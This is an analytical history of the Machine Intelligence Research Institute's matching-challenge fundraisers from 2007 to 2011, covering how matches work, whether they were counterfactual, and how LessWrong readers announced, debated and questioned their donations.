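# Matching-challenge fundraisers and the LessWrong donors of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

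## MIRI, LessWrong and how a matching challenge works

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. Until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which its supporters shortened to SIAI, SI or SingInst. For much of its history it has raised money through matching challenges, in which a few larger donors promise to match other people's gifts made by a deadline, usually dollar for dollar and up to a limit. Many of the appeals went out on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality that MIRI maintained during the early drives.

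Forum readers announced their gifts in public and argued over the terms, so the drives left a fuller record than a small charity's fundraising usually does. The drives also raised the question, common to all matching, of whether the promised money depended on what other donors did. A reader who sent MIRI $100 believing it would become $200 had to rely largely on trust that the matching money depended on that gift.

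### What donors were paying for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the organization with Brian and Sabine Atkins on July 27, 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. At first they planned to build AI themselves. The mission on the tax forms was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By "Friendly", Yudkowsky meant a system whose goals stay good for humans. In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, closer to people who had made money in technology.

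Much of the institute's visible work in the following years was publicity and recruitment. Its best-known activity was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that began in 2006. In the notice for the second one, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007), executive director Tyler Emerson wrote that he had created the event because only a small group of scientists knew what was at stake. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), in which a LessWrong member with no tie to the institute reviewed its tax filings, also lists an outreach blog, an interview series and an introductory video in 2007. A summer intern program followed in 2008. The Visiting Fellows Program, which began in 2009, brought in students and young researchers for two or three months. The institute also reported a theft of $118,803 that year, which Timelines Wiki attributes to a former contractor.

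These were small sums by the standards of the field today. In a February 2011 interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the staff put total spending at around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the institute's president Michael Vassar $60,000 and the chief operating officer $50,000. The fellows program cost some $15,000 a month, mostly for room and board. Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. A drive that raised $250,000, including the match, could therefore fund all of MIRI's work for about six months.

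After that, MIRI gave more of its attention to research. Its summer appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), listed seven research papers among its work since the start of 2010, alongside conferences and a "Rationality Minicamp". In 2012 it spun off its training work as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and that December Singularity University, a separate organization, announced that it had acquired the Summit. MIRI changed its name on January 30, 2013, under Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015. From then on it concentrated on mathematical problems in AI safety, through workshops and technical papers. When Soares (2015), Muehlhauser's successor, launched that summer's fundraiser, he described MIRI simply as a research nonprofit working on "technical obstacles" to beneficial AI. Donors in 2015 were therefore funding rather different work from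 donors in 2007.

### LessWrong and its tie to MIRI

The forum grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgment that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* places Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the blog's earliest listed contributors. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning and AI, known as the Sequences, which he finished in April 2009. In February of that year he had set up LessWrong as a successor site where members could write their own posts, comment and vote. LessWrong soon brought people to the institute, and Timelines Wiki reports that many of the Visiting Fellows had first come across MIRI there.

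Near the top of *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012), MIRI disclosed that it maintained LessWrong with help from a company called Trike Apps, and that its salaried staff wrote much of the core content. It repeated the disclosure a year later, under its new name, in *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013). MIRI was therefore raising money on a site it ran, from readers its own staff had helped to gather, and had no outside host to persuade. But anyone could object in the comments directly beneath the appeal, and some people did.

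The forum was already useful for fundraising by early 2010, when MIRI ran a matched drive for $100,000. *The last days of the singularity challenge* (2010), a LessWrong thread from the end of that drive, included an announcement from the institute's blog that $11,840 was still needed. One reader replied that they had given $10, another had given $250, and a third was "scraping in just under the deadline" after the reminder. Somebody then posted the final total of $100,000. Judging how far MIRI came to depend on such readers requires the donor counts from later drives.

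### The mechanics of a match

In a matching challenge, one or more donors, here called the backers, promise a charity money on the condition that other people give too. The backers set a cap, which is the most they will pay between them, and a match ratio, which is the number of dollars they will pay for each dollar from somebody else. The ratio can be higher than 1:1. In winter 2013, Thiel offered some donors a 3:1 match, so MIRI would receive a total of four dollars for each qualifying dollar they gave.

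The charity then announces the terms and a deadline. In a typical case, MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* said that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the software entrepreneur Edwin Evans would match every contribution dollar for dollar until January 20, 2011, up to $125,000. Below the terms, a progress bar marked in quarters from $0 to $125,000 showed visitors how much of the match was still unclaimed. A charity can also extend the deadline, as MIRI did in winter 2012 when it moved the closing date from January 5 to January 20.

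When the drive closes, the backers pay. If the others have given *G* dollars in all, the ratio is *r* and the cap is *C*, the backers owe *rG* or *C*, whichever is smaller:

total raised = *G* + min(*rG*, *C*)

With a cap of $125,000 and a ratio of 1:1, the sums work out like this:

| Others give | Backers pay | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| $125,000 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
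| $200,000 | $125,000 | $325,000 |

Each extra dollar a donor gives raises the total by two dollars until matching reaches the cap, and by one dollar after that. The third row shows the outcome of the Tallinn-Evans drive. MIRI (2011) reported $125,000 in contributions and $125,000 in matching money, for a total of $250,000.

The dollar figure in a challenge's name can be ambiguous, which causes trouble later. A "$125,000 challenge" may mean that the match is capped at $125,000, as it was here, or that $125,000 is the total including the match. In the summer of 2011 MIRI used both numbers, inviting readers to a $125,000 challenge that would raise "up to $250,000".

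### What a single gift adds

The table is based on the backers doing exactly what they promised, but a donor needs to know more than that. Suppose a woman is thinking of giving $1,000 to the drive in the table. According to the appeal, MIRI will end up $2,000 better off if she gives. Whether that is true depends on two separate facts about other people.

The effect of her $1,000 gift depends partly on whether the backers would have paid anyway. Suppose the other donors give $60,000. If the backers would keep any unclaimed money for themselves, her gift raises the total from $120,000 to $122,000, as advertised. But if they privately intend to give the full $125,000 when the drive ends regardless, MIRI receives $185,000 without her gift and $186,000 with it, so the match adds nothing to her $1,000.

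The other question is whether the remaining donors would have filled the cap anyway. If so, her gift isn't doubled, even if the backers are sincere. If the others give $200,000 regardless, the match is already exhausted, and her $1,000 only moves the total from $325,000 to $326,000. If the others instead stop giving once the bar is full, the drive closes at $250,000 with or without her, and her gift only saves someone else $1,000.

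A match is *counterfactual* if its money would not have reached the charity, or anything the donor values as much, without the donor's gift. A match is *illusory* if its money would have reached the charity whatever other donors did. *Displacement* occurs when one donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same charity, or to give elsewhere. For example, the woman who saves somebody else $1,000 has displaced that person's gift.

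The middle clause in the first definition matters when a backer would withhold the money from MIRI but send it to another group working on the same problem. For a donor who cares about the problem and is indifferent between the two groups, such a match is not counterfactual, because the backer would spend the same amount on the problem either way. The match is not illusory either, because her gift determines which group gets the backer's money.

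A single pledge can also combine an unconditional gift with a conditional one. Muehlhauser reported that, in a later drive, Thiel had promised MIRI $150,000 unconditionally and another $100,000 that depended on MIRI's own fundraising. Only the $100,000 could be a counterfactual match, and only if Thiel would have enforced the condition. Most appeals did not give donors this breakdown. Donors could get some evidence from the progress bar about whether the cap would fill, especially near the deadline, but they had little evidence of the backers' intentions. LessWrong members began to press that point in 2011, and a more general case against matching followed in 2015.

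### Thiel's challenge of 2007

MIRI used challenges before LessWrong existed. The Wikipedia article *Singularity Institute* (2011), as reposted by a blog that year, records a "Fellowship Challenge Grant" that raised $35,000 over three months in 2004. Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 between December 20, 2005 and February 19, 2006, and that drive met its target.

The next challenge was more ambitious. On May 10, 2007, Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported a $400,000 "Online Matching Challenge", backed by Thiel, to fund a long-term research program. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), a post on the longevity research blog Fight Aging!, gives more of the terms. It reproduces a first-person statement, evidently Thiel's, pledging $200,000 in matching funds, with another $50,000 available if donors matched half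 of the challenge within the first 45 days.

The blog's writer called MIRI the nearest thing to a friendly competitor of the Methuselah Foundation, a longevity charity, because the two "knock on many of the same doors" and shared major donors. In 2007 MIRI was seeking money from transhumanists and life-extension enthusiasts. LessWrong's readers were a later audience that presumably overlapped with this one.

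It is unclear whether the $400,000 was the cap on matching funds or the total including the donations they matched. The announcement thanked "matching fund donors" in the plural, which suggests a $400,000 cap with Thiel supplying half, and a summary that a commenter later quoted on LessWrong gives the same split. But the Wikipedia article calls the previous drive a "$200,000" challenge when Thiel's cap was $100,000, so that figure includes the matched donations. If MIRI counted the same way in 2007, the $400,000 was Thiel's $200,000 plus an equal sum from other donors.

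The result is also uncertain. Both notices date from the launch, and no record of the final total from that time has turned up. If one exists, it would most likely be in archived copies of MIRI's website from 2007. Four years later, while LessWrong readers were discussing another drive, one commenter tentatively recalled that the 2007 challenge had not reached even half its target by the deadline. Another replied, also tentatively, that it had made "more like $270K".

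They could both be right if $400,000 was the cap and the $270,000 included matching money at 1:1. In that case, other donors had given about $135,000, a third of what the challenge called for. If the $400,000 already included the match, $270,000 was two thirds of the goal and the first commenter misremembered.

*SIAI—An Examination* lists $125,000 from Thiel for 2007, along with $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Thiel's total is $75,000 less than he had pledged, which is roughly what one would expect if the drive fell short and he paid only what the terms required. If so, this would be an early instance of a backer keeping the unclaimed part of a match. The evidence is weak, however, because the figures cover the whole year without identifying which gifts belonged to the challenge, and some of the matching money may have arrived in 2008.

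The commenter who remembered the shortfall also thought that Thiel had probably used the challenge to judge how much popular support MIRI had, and that the poor response had probably reduced what he gave afterwards. If it did, his giving had recovered by the time of the interview with GiveWell, when MIRI's staff said he had given twice the 2007 figure over the previous year.

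## The Tallinn-Evans challenge of 2010–11 and how a forum thread raised money

By the end of 2010, MIRI had a forum full of sympathetic readers, which it had lacked during the 2007 challenge backed by Thiel. MIRI opened the Tallinn-Evans challenge on its blog on December 21, and within a week a LessWrong member had copied the announcement to the forum. The $125,000 match ran until January 20, 2011.

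MIRI introduced Evans, who ran a mobile-app company called Quinly, as a long-time donor and Tallinn as a newer one. Tallinn later gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson invited applications in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022). MIRI asked readers to think in terms of "optimal philanthropy", meaning the most expected benefit to humanity per dollar, but gave no estimate of that benefit. It described its past year's work, including a Singularity Summit with more than 600 attendees. It also quoted Tallinn, who expected machines to displace humans as the dominant species this century and thought there would be only one chance to manage the change well.

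Donors reached the cap, and MIRI published *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) on the closing day. In it, MIRI told supporters that it depended entirely on individual donors and invited everyone who had given to be listed on a public page with their name, location and reason for giving. LessWrong readers had already been announcing their gifts for weeks.

### Gifts announced in public

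A member called Kaj started the forum thread, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), and disclosed having been one of MIRI's Visiting Fellows that year. Readers reported their donations in the comments, often in a single line. The gifts ranged from about $15 to a check for $13,200, whose sender assured another reader that it was in the mail. Most of the others were between $100 and $1,000. A college student sent $100. Someone paying in Indian rupees sent $500 and admitted it was a financial strain, and another reader gave $500 and put off buying a laptop.

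Other members rewarded these comments with upvotes, which LessWrong totals as karma. They also joked about the trade, and one wrote, "SIAI has succeeded in monetizing Less Wrong by selling karma points." Larks claimed to loathe MIRI but to want to turn money into karma, and gave $100. That comment soon had 15 karma, while Leonhart had 14 for an earlier gift of £300, or about $450. Larks divided $450 by 14 to get an exchange rate of $32 a point, at which the $100 had earned 3 points and the joke the other 12. Somebody else proposed a logarithmic scale, which credited the gift with 10.5 points and the joke with 4.5. A reader who had upvoted the comment about the $13,200 check then pointed out that it had only 5 points and, at Larks's rate, was still owed more than 400.

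The jokes had some basis, because a reader can upvote a comment only once, whatever the size of the gift. Karma therefore depends on how many people approve. In these examples it hardly rose with the amount donated, although the members were comparing scores that were still changing. This gave people a reason to donate something and say so, but little reason to donate more.

The example of other donors may have done more to raise the amounts. One reader announced a gift of €500, about $655, expressly to encourage others. Another gave "a little extra" and credited social pressure from everyone else's donations. A third gave £10, reasoning that a small gift now would make a larger one more likely later. Someone replied naming two psychological effects that might explain this, and congratulated the donor on turning a bug into a feature. These readers knew what was influencing them, and many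 welcomed it.

One reader set up a private match inside the public one. This person had never donated a significant amount before and offered $500 if somebody else would give $1,000. A member with the handle wmorgan answered with $1,000. The first reader then paid, joking that wmorgan might have been bluffing, and neither could check whether the other would have given anyway.

Rain's gift drew the longest discussion. Rain gave $2,700, the whole balance of a bank account, and later added $850. One admirer compared Rain to the widow in the Gospel of Mark who gives everything she has, and felt influenced by the declaration. Others asked whether emptying an account was rational. Rain answered that it was safe in this case, citing a secure job, other savings in stocks and bonds, and family who would help in a crisis.

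The argument then moved to an imaginary donor, John, who has a reliable job and an overdraft but no other safety net. A commenter gave John a 3% chance of losing the job, scored the gift to MIRI at 27 units of utility and the hardship at −300, and calculated the expected value of giving:

0.97 × 27 + 0.03 × (−300) = 17.19

Keeping the money in savings was valued at 0.97, so John should give. An opponent replied that this answer followed from the choice of −300, and that most people would rate eviction and ruined credit as far worse. At these odds, the expected value falls to zero when the hardship is about 32 times as bad as the gift is good. The opponent advised giving less now, building up a reserve and giving more later. Evidently, readers who applauded generosity were also willing to tell a donor that a gift might be too large.

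### The essay behind the announcements

One reader thought Yudkowsky's essay *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009) was "almost certainly the primary reason" so many people were announcing their gifts. He argued there that people who pride themselves on their reasoning are bad at acting together because they voice disagreement and keep agreement to themselves.

In his 2009 essay *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, Yudkowsky begins with the yearly appeal at the synagogue he had to attend when he was young. The rabbi and the treasurer explained the expenses, and then members called out their pledges from their seats. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an online appeal he once wrote for a young nonprofit. The essay originally left the nonprofit unnamed, but a later version identifies it as MIRI. He sent the appeal to several mailing lists, whose readers were largely programmers, libertarians, science-fiction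 fans and the like.

Almost at once, people wrote to the lists to explain why they would not give. Some questioned MIRI's mission, and others suggested funders it could approach but did not offer to contact them. Meanwhile, donations were arriving through PayPal, including one of $111.11 with a cheerful note, but none of the donors wrote to the lists. As far as each donor knew, nobody else had given, and when they checked the lists the next day they found only arguments against donating.

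Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when people misjudge what their group thinks because those who differ keep quiet. Yudkowsky associates it with cults, where support looks unanimous because doubters stay silent, but on his mailing lists it was the supporters who stayed silent, so everybody saw only objections. He blames a culture in which people show intelligence by finding flaws and are embarrassed by strong feeling. He observes that nobody at a conference minds a line of questioners disputing the speaker's slides, but a line of people waiting to say that they agreed with everything would be unnerving.

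He preferred something close to the synagogue's approach. Donors would announce their gifts without drama, people with nothing to give would stay silent, and objectors would speak at an earlier or later time. If readers would not go that far, he asked that supporters at least speak as publicly as opponents.

The request that supporters speak up is reasonable, because a person deciding whether to give learns more from hearing both sides. Asking objectors to choose another time is more doubtful, since an objection is most useful to a donor who is still deciding, and Yudkowsky had raised money for MIRI himself. His evidence is his memory of one appeal, and he had no comparison to show that the donors' silence had reduced donations. He also doesn't mention that once public pledges persuade other people to give, the number of pledges is no longer a good guide to how many people independently judged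 the charity worth supporting.

In practice LessWrong adopted the more modest version of the norm. Announcements of gifts dominated the thread, but objections also appeared there while the drive was still open. Readers were also quick to defend people who had given only a little. When Plasmon, who had never given to a charity before, reported a small donation, someone asked whether it was pointless, citing an argument popular on the forum that donors should give everything to the most effective charity. Another reader was uncomfortable with that response to a donor, and a third pointed out that a gift can do good without doing the most good possible.

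### How much the thread brought in

A reader who had just given $1,370 noticed that the progress bar had stood at $8,500 beforehand, and estimated that the gifts mentioned in the thread totaled about $6,700. Taking those figures at face value, LessWrong readers had given 79% of the money so far.

This is weak evidence about the drive as a whole, because the bar had reached only 7% of the target and people who read a forum every day are likely to hear of an appeal first. The two figures may also cover different gifts, since a donor could announce a check after mailing it, before MIRI received it and moved the bar. And the $6,700 was one reader's rough sum of what people said they gave, which nobody verified.

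During the drive, readers announced gifts totaling at least $30,000, counting only those with amounts stated in dollars or easily converted to dollars. That is about a quarter of the $125,000, and the $13,200 check makes up more than two fifths of the announced total. If the donors all sent what they said, LessWrong readers gave at least this much, and probably more, since anyone could read the thread and donate without commenting. But the total doesn't measure how much money the thread caused people to give, because one donor had sent $100 the day before commenting and others were regular supporters.

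The match also changed when people gave. One reader had made a yearly donation just before hearing of the challenge, so they moved up their next one, of at least $1,000, to fall within the matching period. Another resolved to check for an upcoming match before every future donation. The thread also includes advice to save up the year's donations, give them when a match comes along, and give on December 31 if none does.

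If the backers would have kept their unclaimed money, a donor who waits for a match helps MIRI, because the same gift would have gone unmatched in another month. But the drive's total then includes money that MIRI would have received at another time of year, so it overstates how much the appeal increased giving. Donors who learn to wait also leave MIRI with less money between drives.

### Matching as a bargain between donors

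One reader objected to the offer itself, saying that if the backers could spare the money and were willing for MIRI to have it, withholding it until other people donated by a deadline sounded "a lot like coercion/blackmail".

In reply, another reader described the match as a bargain between equals. Suppose A and B have a dollar each. Each would rather spend it on luxuries than have MIRI receive $1, but would give it up for MIRI to receive $2. Each will therefore donate only if the other does too.

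Some numbers make this easier to check. Let a dollar of luxuries be worth 1 to the person who spends it, and let each dollar that MIRI receives be worth 0.7 to A and 0.7 to B. (If the values simply add up, any figure between 0.5 and 1 fits the description.) In each cell A's payoff comes first:

| | B gives $1 | B keeps $1 |
|---|---|---|
| A gives $1 | 1.4, 1.4 | 0.7, 1.7 |
| A keeps $1 | 1.7, 0.7 | 1, 1 |

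If B gives, A gets 1.7 by keeping the dollar and 1.4 by giving it. If B keeps, A gets 1 by keeping and 0.7 by giving. A therefore keeps the dollar either way, and so does B, so they get 1 each when they could have had 1.4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A can escape it by promising to give if B gives and to keep the dollar if B does not. B then gets 1.4 by giving and 1 by keeping, so B gives.

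The commenter thought such situations were common. Many people in rich countries won't give large sums to save lives in poor countries, but would give $1,000 if that caused everyone else in the rich world to do the same. A matching drive offers a similar deal on a smaller scale.

Whether this answers the charge of blackmail depends on what A would have done without the deal. If A would have kept the dollar, the offer raises B's payoff from 1 to 1.4, and B loses nothing by turning it down. If A would have given regardless, B could have had 1.7 for doing nothing, so A's condition leaves B 0.3 worse off. The complaint therefore has some force against a backer who was going to give anyway.

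The defence therefore holds only if the backers valued a dollar in MIRI's hands less than a dollar in their own. If A instead valued a dollar in MIRI's hands at $1.20, A would give regardless of what B did, and the condition would be a bluff. Some LessWrong members suspected the following summer that such offers were bluffs. The defence also requires that a backer who keeps the money spends it on himself rather than giving it to another charity that B likes nearly as much.

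MIRI's appeal gives some reason to doubt the first of these assumptions, since it quoted Tallinn as saying that the importance of its work "cannot be overestimated". A backer who believed that might be expected to give unconditionally. But people can think a cause is very important and still limit what they spend on it, and a match might persuade them to exceed that limit. MIRI did not tell donors what would happen to any unclaimed money. Donors claimed the full match, so the backers never had to show whether they would have withheld the remainder.

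### The charity nearest to hand

Even a genuine match is a poor reason to give to the wrong charity. A member, srdiamond, asked how likely it was that LessWrong readers had found the most efficient charity by chance. Finding it would take research, and srdiamond suspected that readers had picked the charity that came most readily to mind.

One reader answered that this argument would count against every donation and every other action, because nobody can show that what they are doing is the best thing possible. That is true, but it doesn't address the suspicion about how readers had made their choice. A more direct reply to that suspicion was that the people behind MIRI had analyzed the problem and were devoting their lives to it, and that one reason to join a forum of careful thinkers is that good ideas are easier to find there. On this view, being close at hand counted in MIRI's favor.

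MIRI ran the forum itself, which weakens this reply, because readers would have come across MIRI there whether or not it was the best charity. Another commenter, who partly agreed with MIRI's defenders, also doubted that having intelligent supporters proved much. Jonathan Sarfati, for example, is a chess master and published chemist, but also a prominent young-earth creationist. If clever people care about a cause, that is a reason to look into it, but not strong evidence that they are right.

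Someone else explained why this kind of argument tends to go in circles. An outsider says that far too many groups conclude their own cause is the best one. The members answer that they reached their conclusion honestly, and the outsider says that far too many groups believe that too. If the members then say they have trained themselves to avoid such mistakes, the outsider can give the same reply.

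LessWrong members voted srdiamond's comment down. One of them blamed its combination of mistakes and a snide tone, and would have forgiven either alone. Another reader was disheartened that a community of "rationalists" was so quick to muffle dissent. Donors in this thread gained karma while srdiamond lost it, but the comment's tone makes it hard to tell how the forum would have treated a politer one.

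Other skeptics were less hostile. One respected MIRI's staff but thought their approach would probably not help produce a Friendly AI, and preferred to earn interest on the money until there was better evidence. Some donors were hardly more hopeful. One estimated a 90% chance that MIRI would fail and humanity would be extinct by 2100, and was giving in the hope of lowering it.

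## The summer 2011 challenge and the first doubts about the match

Six months after the Tallinn-Evans drive closed, MIRI made its donors the same offer. According to MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), backers would match every donation dollar for dollar until August 31, up to $125,000. MIRI wanted the money for research and for that October's Singularity Summit. Donors again gave enough to reach the cap, but this time some asked whether the backers would really keep their money if nobody matched it.

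MIRI named nineteen backers, counting one couple together. Evans was among them again, along with the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek, a company called Quixey, and Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell, who had been among MIRI's largest donors in 2007. The list also included Louie Helm, MIRI's contact for donors that August, and several LessWrong members, one of them listed under the forum handle Clippy. MIRI did not publish each backer's share, but an even split would be about $6,600 each.

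One reader welcomed "such a broad base of sponsors" and gave $2,000 on top of their usual yearly donation. Others announced their gifts in the comments on *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, much as they had in the winter. Rain emptied a bank account again, this time giving $5,100. Rain denied being an ascetic, citing a Netflix subscription and having given away only 26% of gross income the year before. An intern gave £300, a tenth of their summer pay before tax. Another donor gave about $1,047, a third of 1,000π dollars, and had their employer, Google, match it.

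MIRI's appeal contained no estimate of what a dollar would achieve, so readers discussed one from a recorded talk, which put the benefit of reducing the risk of human extinction at eight lives per dollar. One commenter worked out what that would require. With several billion people alive, eight lives is roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. MIRI's staff had told GiveWell that they spent around $500,000 a year, so doubling the budget for a year would have to prevent extinction with a probability of

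500,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/2,000

The commenter did not find this obviously crazy, but would not have believed it about an organization just because the organization said so. Another reader called the talk's numbers unjustified and thought people reason badly about quantities this large. A genuine match would at best double the value of a gift, which is little help to a donor who suspects the estimate is a hundred times too high.

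### Pressure to give now

One commenter remembered the winter drive, expected more to follow, and accused MIRI of creating an "artificial sense of urgency" with phrases such as "Donate now". The commenter donated despite the "dark arts alarm bells" this set off. On LessWrong, "dark arts" means persuasion that exploits people's biases instead of giving them reasons.

The joking reply was that LessWrong was the only place where anyone would call ordinary fundraising techniques dark arts while lamenting, in a neighboring article, the poor image of "beheading corpses and then making them rise again". The quoted phrase refers to cryonics, which means freezing dead people, or just their heads, in the hope of reviving them later.

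The complaint still applies even though charities use such phrases all the time. A deadline is a reason to hurry only if the offer won't come back, and MIRI's had come back within six months. One donor, who gave $500, wanted MIRI to publish a schedule of its major matching grants, perhaps once a year. A schedule would have been more candid, but it would also have encouraged people to save their gifts for the next match, as some had resolved to do in the winter.

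Another reader was bothered that the donation form had $1,000 already filled in. They recognized this as anchoring, in which people choose a figure closer to the first number they see, and said it made them uncomfortable about contributing at all. They suggested showing the average gift so far, as a sale of independent video games was doing.

### A second appeal in August

Yudkowsky posted a separate request on the forum, *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* (2011), when the total was $31,000. He asked readers to help pay for hiring Luke Muehlhauser, known there as lukeprog, who became executive director later that year. He asked donors to write "Luke" in the comment field or on the check, and their gifts would count toward the match. A staff member soon thanked everyone who had given in the previous couple of days and reported a new total of $39,695, about 32% of the cap.

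Some readers wondered what writing "Luke" on a check would accomplish. One asked whether the separate appeal was a psychological trick to increase donations. Another would have preferred a Kickstarter campaign, and asked what would happen to the money if MIRI decided it could not afford to hire Luke. One of MIRI's representatives wrote in the comments, "I know we want Luke." Donors to this appeal had much the same problem as donors to a match, because MIRI might have done what their gifts were supposed to make possible even without them.

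A longer argument concerned the Rationality Minicamp, a week of training that Muehlhauser had helped to run. MIRI called it "wildly successful" in its announcement, and Yudkowsky called it "highly successful" in his post. A member named SilasBarta asked how anyone could tell, and by another reader's count had to ask three times before getting an answer.

In the comments on *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI*, the organizers explained that participants and a comparison group had completed a survey on topics such as income, happiness and relationships, and would repeat it a year later. The comparison group was applicants who had passed the first screening but not the last. Critics pointed out that the people MIRI had picked might do better anyway, and an organizer agreed that this weakened the data. A former Visiting Fellow added that most of the benefit of their own stay had faded within months.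 Muehlhauser agreed that outsiders were right to be skeptical because they had seen almost no evidence. Yudkowsky's post now describes the minicamp as "well-received", presumably because of this exchange.

### Chapters in exchange for donations

Yudkowsky also appealed to a larger audience. He was publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online, a novel-length fan fiction in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. In a note to its readers that August, he wrote that the challenge had reached only $39,000, which he found "somewhat worrying", and tied the release of finished chapters to the total:

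| Donations toward the match | One new chapter every |
|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 6 days |
| $50,000 | 5 days |
| $75,000 | 4 days |
| $125,000 | 3 days |

The total at the end of August would set the pace from then on. Five chapters would take 30 days to appear at the slowest pace and 15 at the fastest.

This worked like the match. Yudkowsky had already written the chapters and could have released them as fast as he liked, just as the backers could have given their money at once. But his readers could see when each chapter came out and check whether he kept to the terms. Donors had no comparable way to find out what the backers did with unclaimed money.

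Everybody would get the chapters at the same time, including people who gave nothing. A reader with $50 to spare was unlikely to push the total over a threshold and could hope that others would. Yudkowsky could also offer larger donors recognition. When somebody reported giving $10,000, he asked whether the donor wanted credit with his "thousands of fanatic readers". He also asked for the name on the check so that he could work out how close the four-day threshold was without counting the money twice.

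### The late surge

Donors reached the cap near midnight on August 29, two days early, according to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011). With the match, the drive raised $250,000. One donor, who remembered that it had raised less than $30,000 about two weeks earlier, was astonished and asked for a timeline. Another wondered when the announcement about the chapters came relative to the "hockey stick", the sudden upturn in donations.

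Yudkowsky's chapter schedule gives a rough idea of how sharply donations picked up. He had told readers the next chapter would come on August 30 unless the challenge reached $50,000 sooner. If he was posting every six days, the previous chapter had appeared on August 24, when the total was still under $50,000. More than $75,000, or three fifths of the cap, would then have arrived in about five days.

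The chapters influenced some people. One donor had planned to wait until the last day to see whether the match would fill, but gave MIRI $1,000 early, saying "Eliezer forced my hand". However, this donor was already thinking of giving. If most of the money came from people like that, the chapters made donations arrive a few days sooner but didn't increase them much.

Other things happening at around the same time may also have brought in donations. The deadline was approaching, and MIRI's earlier drives had also filled up toward the end. The Tallinn-Evans challenge went from 7% of its target to the full amount with no chapters on offer. The appeal for Muehlhauser reached a daily reader of LessWrong who had not heard of the challenge, and who gave $1,000. MIRI also emailed its mailing list. Individual donors could not always separate these causes. A self-described starving 20-year-old student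 gave $50 and credited "Something about Help Fund Luke, The Summer Challenge, and HPMOR", the last being the fan fiction.

The accounting may also have contributed. MIRI counted a pledge of monthly donations at its full value for the next 12 months, so a reader who resumed giving €10 a month could add €120 to the total at once. Rain had evidently pledged about $1,000 a month, since another reader estimated that fifty such donors would bring in $600,000 a year. That pledge would have added $12,000, almost a tenth of the cap. A few pledges of this size could raise the total steeply, although MIRI would not have all the cash for another year.

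Comparing a record of daily totals with the dates of the chapters and emails would narrow down the explanations, but it would not show what the same people would have given by August 31 if Yudkowsky had offered them nothing.

Another reader also rebuked the donor who had meant to wait, pointing out that a person who waits gets the best information about the match but denies it to everyone else. If the bar shows $60,000 while people who are waiting plan to give another $70,000, a donor who sees room under the cap will wrongly expect her gift to be doubled.

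### What the backers would do with the money

The winter's objector had found it coercive for backers to withhold money they could spare, but a commenter called bentarm doubted that they would withhold it at all. In the comments on *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, bentarm described its premise as being that some twenty of MIRI's regular donors had spare money they would give only if somebody else gave the same amount. Bentarm saw no reason why they would not give it to MIRI anyway when the matching period ended, unless they had signed a binding agreement to "blow the money on a giant party".

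GiveWell, Jeff Kaufman and Ben Hoffman later developed this suspicion that a match is illusory into a case against charity matching in general. It was especially plausible here because the backers were regular MIRI donors, who would probably have given again without a match.

One of the backers took up the idea of a party. This person had budgeted $1,100 that they did not expect to spend, and described a "totally non-binding plan" for it. If donors met the challenge in full, MIRI would get the $1,100 and a matching $1,100 from Microsoft. If they met only 80% of it, the backer and Microsoft would each give MIRI $880, and the backer's remaining $220 would pay for a party that would not otherwise have happened.

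The backer called this a threefold multiplier on about 1% of the $125,000, since each reader's dollar would bring in a dollar from the backer and another from Microsoft. Before bentarm's comment, the plan had been "somewhat different", with an estimated multiplier of at least 2.9. The objection seems to have led one backer to make the condition a little stricter.

This is a good answer, but it covers only $1,100. If all the other backers were going to pay in full regardless, an extra dollar from a reader would release a little under one cent from this backer and the same from Microsoft, so MIRI would gain about $1.02. MIRI would gain the advertised $2 only if the other backers had similar plans, and readers could not tell from the list of names whether they did.

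The name Clippy on the list belonged to someone who posted in the character of an AI that cares only about making paperclips, a standard example on the forum of a machine with a harmless-sounding goal and disastrous consequences. When a reader objected that accepting Clippy's money was a conflict of interest, another jokingly argued that it was better than a human's money, because MIRI would gain resources and a paperclip maximizer would lose them. The argument is right about matching, since money that would otherwise have been spent on making paperclips makes a very good match.

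Another reply to bentarm was that a challenge is valuable because it attracts publicity, so a backer could want to take part even if the money was going to MIRI anyway. A deadline and a progress bar give people something to talk about, and at least one regular reader donated after hearing of the drive late. Publicity explains why MIRI would hold a challenge, but it gives readers no reason to believe that a gift doubles. If publicity is all the match provides, MIRI could get much of it by announcing the backers' gifts and setting an ordinary target for everyone else.

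### The public support test

In a different reply, a commenter explained why MIRI might need small donations even from people whose gifts released no matching money. According to a passage the commenter quoted, evidently from MIRI's own fundraising material, US tax law "prohibits public charities from getting too much support from big donors", and MIRI was running short of "public support", so small gifts mattered.

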